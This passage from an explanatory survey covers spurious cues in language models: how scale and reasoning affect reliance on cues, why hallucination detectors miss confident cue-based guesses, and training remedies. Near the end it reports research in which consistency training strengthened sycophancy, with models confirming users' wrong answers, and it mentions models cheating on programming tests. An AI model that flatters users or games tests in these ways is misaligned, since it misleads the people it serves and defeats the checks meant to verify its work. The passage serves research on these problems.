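*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) also found that larger models were more susceptible to cues in a prompt. A cue could affect a model even if it appeared in only one of the prompt's examples.

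Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of cue. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much mentioning a word makes a model favor it as the answer to an unrelated or conflicting question. The researchers placed different texts before phrases such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the word's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The table shows the average changes for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models.

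| Example of text before the phrase | Word measured | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | +9.69 | +2.30 |
| "Calculator." | Calculator | +0.82 | +1.97 |

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against a token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. The boost from a false statement therefore fell from a factor of about 16,000 to 10, while the boost from a random word rose from about 2 to 7. Larger models seem better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned, but also more prone to copying. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

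These are old, small models, and such trends don't always continue. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected 11 datasets on which larger models did worse, but some of the trends reversed when researchers tested even larger models.

### Confident guesses from a surname

A cue can make a wrong answer more likely and also hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible answers that are false or invented. For example, many people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, so a model may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone with such a surname whom it has never read about.

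To control the strength of such a cue, they generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with details such as each person's birth city, university and employer. They matched surnames to particular values, such as a certain city. Each person received the matching value with probability ρ, and otherwise a value chosen at random. If there are k possible values, then:

P(matching value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

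With 200 possible cities, for example, the surname predicts the city 0.5% of the time when ρ is 0 and about 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on texts about half of these people and kept the other half for testing. They tried several ways to detect hallucinations. Most relied on signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the answer or a wide spread of probability over alternatives. Another used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9.

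In the example with 200 cities, a model has no basis for guessing a stranger's birth city when ρ is 0, so it should give each city a probability of about 0.5%. It may give nearly 100% to a city it has learned for a particular person, so a detector could catch guesses by flagging every answer below 50%. When ρ is 0.9, the model gives a guess based on the surname about 90%, so the detector would not flag it even if it were wrong.

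They also prove a version of this for a simplified learning method. Suppose a cue predicts one of two labels 99% of the time. As the training data grow, the method's confidence in new cases with that cue approaches 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a detector with any lower threshold will miss its errors in those cases. A method that only memorized its training examples would be easy to check, but it couldn't generalize.

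High confidence can be justified. If surnames still predict cities among new people, guesses made with 90% confidence will be right about 90% of the time. But the confidence doesn't show whether the model has learned about the person or only about the surname, and it stays high even if surnames stop predicting cities.

Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people didn't solve the problem. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and also recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. This happened at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper calls these hallucinations "immune to model scaling", but that range is too narrow to support the claim.

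Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate the strength of each association. They divided the number of articles that mentioned both the names in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mentioned either. When this overlap was higher, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more often over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. When overlap was highest, most detectors did barely better than guessing on the two smaller models. These results agree with the controlled experiment, but they don't prove that spurious correlations caused the errors, because high overlap may also mean that a topic is familiar.

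### Longer reasoning

When a model writes intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. In the car wash question, once a model has written "the car must be at the car wash", this statement can outweigh the association between short distances and walking.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) give two conditions for written steps to remove the influence of a cue. The steps have to capture the logic of the problem, and the final answer has to depend only on the steps. Models often fail the second condition because the original question, including the cue, is still in their input. The cue may then determine the answer while the steps merely justify it. A misleading cue can also affect the steps themselves, as it did in the medical questions.

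Gui and Ji tested GPT-4o on logic problems with ordinary content and on versions rewritten with unlikely content. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 67% to 80% on the unlikely versions but only from 85% to 86.5% on the ordinary ones, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 6. Adding worked examples to the prompt widened the gap again to 13 points, possibly because the examples introduced new cues.

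Reasoning can also change the effect of size. Yuan and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models relied more on cues when they answered directly, but the largest did best on most of the datasets when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning doesn't remove every bias, however. The reasoning model o1 still decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones.

Longer answers can make a model less accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. On those problems, requiring short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points and reduced their disadvantage from 44 points to 15. The paper attributes most of the large models' failures to excessive reasoning. But the researchers had selected problems on which large models did badly, so some improvement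 was likely after any change of prompt.

### Consistent and variable errors

Longer reasoning may also change how predictable a model's errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0). The table compares two models that are both right 40% of the time.

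| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% A, 60% B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 40% A and 20% each for B, C and D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |

For the model that often chooses B, the average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so bias² is (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6² = 0.72. Taking the most common answer from many attempts would give the wrong answer for this model and the right one for the model that spreads its errors. Repeated attempts therefore help little against a shortcut that usually leads to the same wrong answer.

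Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and other tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

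This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the variation, since a model may write more on attempts where it is already uncertain. When the models were instead given a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions variance tended to make up a larger share of the error, although this trend was noisy. In a separate test, averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

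### Changing the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of examples to the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 pizza reviews are positive, but only 10 of 100 sushi reviews are. A developer can copy every review, swap the food and keep the label. Each food then has 200 reviews, 100 of them positive, so the food no longer predicts the label. Other edits can change "amazing" to "greasy" and reverse the label, which teaches the model to rely on words that express the reviewer's opinion.

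The developer needs to know what to edit and whether the edit changes the correct answer. A careless editor can also add new cues, as the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses did.

Developers can also generate new training examples with fewer spurious correlations. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) tried this with three models stronger than the basic version of BERT, and the models' accuracy rose by an average of only 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

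### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Developers can instead keep the data and change the training objective. As *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) explains, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the group where the model does worst, rather than the average loss.

Suppose the cue points to the right answer in 95% of examples and to the wrong one in the other 5%. One model follows the cue with 95% confidence, while another uses the core feature and gives the right answer 78% probability in both groups.

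| | Loss where the cue is right | Loss where the cue is wrong | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the cue | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Model using the core feature | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training selects the cue because its average loss is lower (0.20 versus 0.25), while group DRO selects the core feature. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. If the developers grouped the reviews by length when the real cue was the food, the cue could work for most examples in both groups, and the model could still rely on it. A large model might also memorize the few exceptions, which would make the worst-group loss low in training but not on new examples.

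Just Train Twice is a method that doesn't need group labels. Developers train a model, find the training examples it gets wrong, and give those more weight when they train again. This works only if the first model makes useful mistakes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tried it on movie reviews, 99% of which had a planted cue, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. A small Llama model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples, and the second round of training didn't help.

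### Replacing names with letters

Gui and Ji's causality-aware post-training removes a class of cues by replacing the events in a problem with symbols. GPT-4o-mini identifies an event, such as husbands setting an alarm, and replaces it with a placeholder. A program then assigns the placeholder a random capital letter. The letters change from example to example, so the model can't learn to associate a letter with a particular answer. Questions put to the trained model go through the same conversion.

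The table shows results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that was trained to write its reasoning on the logic problems.

| Training data | Method | Ordinary content | Unlikely content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Standard | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| 100 examples | With letters | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 90% of the dataset | Standard | 100.0% | 74.0% |
| 90% of the dataset | With letters | 99.5% | 93.0% |

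The letters made the model much better at the unlikely problems. Gui and Ji write that performance on ordinary problems never fell by more than 3 percentage points, but it fell by 12 points with 100 training examples.

The method also improved results on CLadder when training data were scarce. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because a simple classifier can answer most CLadder questions by comparing numbers, and replacing names with letters leaves those numbers in place. Replacing names makes sense only when they don't affect the answer. To answer a question about drug interactions, for example, the model needs the names of the drugs.

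### Changing how the model represents a cue

Singh used probes on two models with about 1 billion parameters each. One probe predicted the correct label from a model's activity, and the other predicted the cue. Each probe uses a pattern of activity, called a direction, to tell two classes apart. If the two probes' directions overlap, changing the cue can also push the model toward a different answer. Singh measured the overlap as the absolute cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Singh then penalized this overlap during training.

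In the test with capital letters, the penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy on reviews without the cue from 69.6% to 79.6%. It also helped with overlapping words in MultiNLI. It didn't help when the cue was a label such as "Speaker 1:", even though the probes could easily detect it, because the directions hardly overlapped and the penalty had little to change.

All four reported improvements, two for each model, were exactly 10.0 percentage points. Separate results rarely match so closely, so the method needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

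In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited models without retraining them. They took up to 20 math problems that a model solved only without an irrelevant detail, and compared its internal activity with and without the detail. This gave directions in that activity associated with using irrelevant details and with repeatedly doubting sound steps. They then removed those directions from selected connections in the model. For example, if the unwanted direction is the first of two coordinates, the edit changes a connection from (3, 4) to (0, 4).

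Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on problems with irrelevant details and by 2 points on the original problems. The gap between the two shrank from 17.6% of the original accuracy to 2.5%. All the tests used mathematics problems, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the added details. Such details can be ambiguous, as in the retest of GSM-Symbolic, so an edited model might sometimes ignore information that matters.

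### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt. It doesn't require correct answers. In one method, the model answers a question three times, and training reinforces the answer it was most confident in.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had deliberately given bad habits. They had trained some on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with positive ratings. They then tested whether these models still followed the cue when it pointed to the wrong rating.

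Consistency training did not reliably reinforce or remove this shortcut. With the five methods that train a model on its own answers, reliance on the cue fell in half of 173 runs. The other two methods, which directly train a model to respond similarly to two versions of a prompt, also had no statistically significant effect.

The five methods usually made sycophancy worse, however, and reduced it in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani had trained the models on math problems in which a user always suggested the right answer. Agreeing was therefore a perfect shortcut, and the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

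Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are already stable. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template. Cheating on programming tests took many forms, and consistency training often reduced it. Earlier post-training seemed to protect against increased sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by an average of about 20 percentage points in Llama models without earlier post-training and hardly changed in those with it.

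### Do developers need to know the cue?

The remedies differ in how much developers need to know before they start.

| Remedy | What developers need to know about the cue |
|---|---|
| Larger model or longer reasoning | Nothing |
| Averaging repeated answers | Nothing, but consistent errors remain |
| Just Train Twice | Nothing, but the first model must get some exceptions wrong |
| Consistency across repeated answers | Nothing, but stable shortcuts may get stronger |
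| Replacing names with letters | That the answer doesn't depend on the names |
| Weight editing | The general kind of distraction, with some examples |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | Which features to edit and how the edits affect the answer |
| Group DRO | Which group each training example belongs to |
| Singh's probe penalty | Which examples contain the cue, at least for training the probe |

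Even a remedy that works without this knowledge needs a test in which the cue fails.

Training on known spurious patterns may help with unknown ones, at least in models that process images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 such patterns in questions about images. Training on artificial examples made models more accurate on patterns they hadn't seen, but lowered their overall performance.
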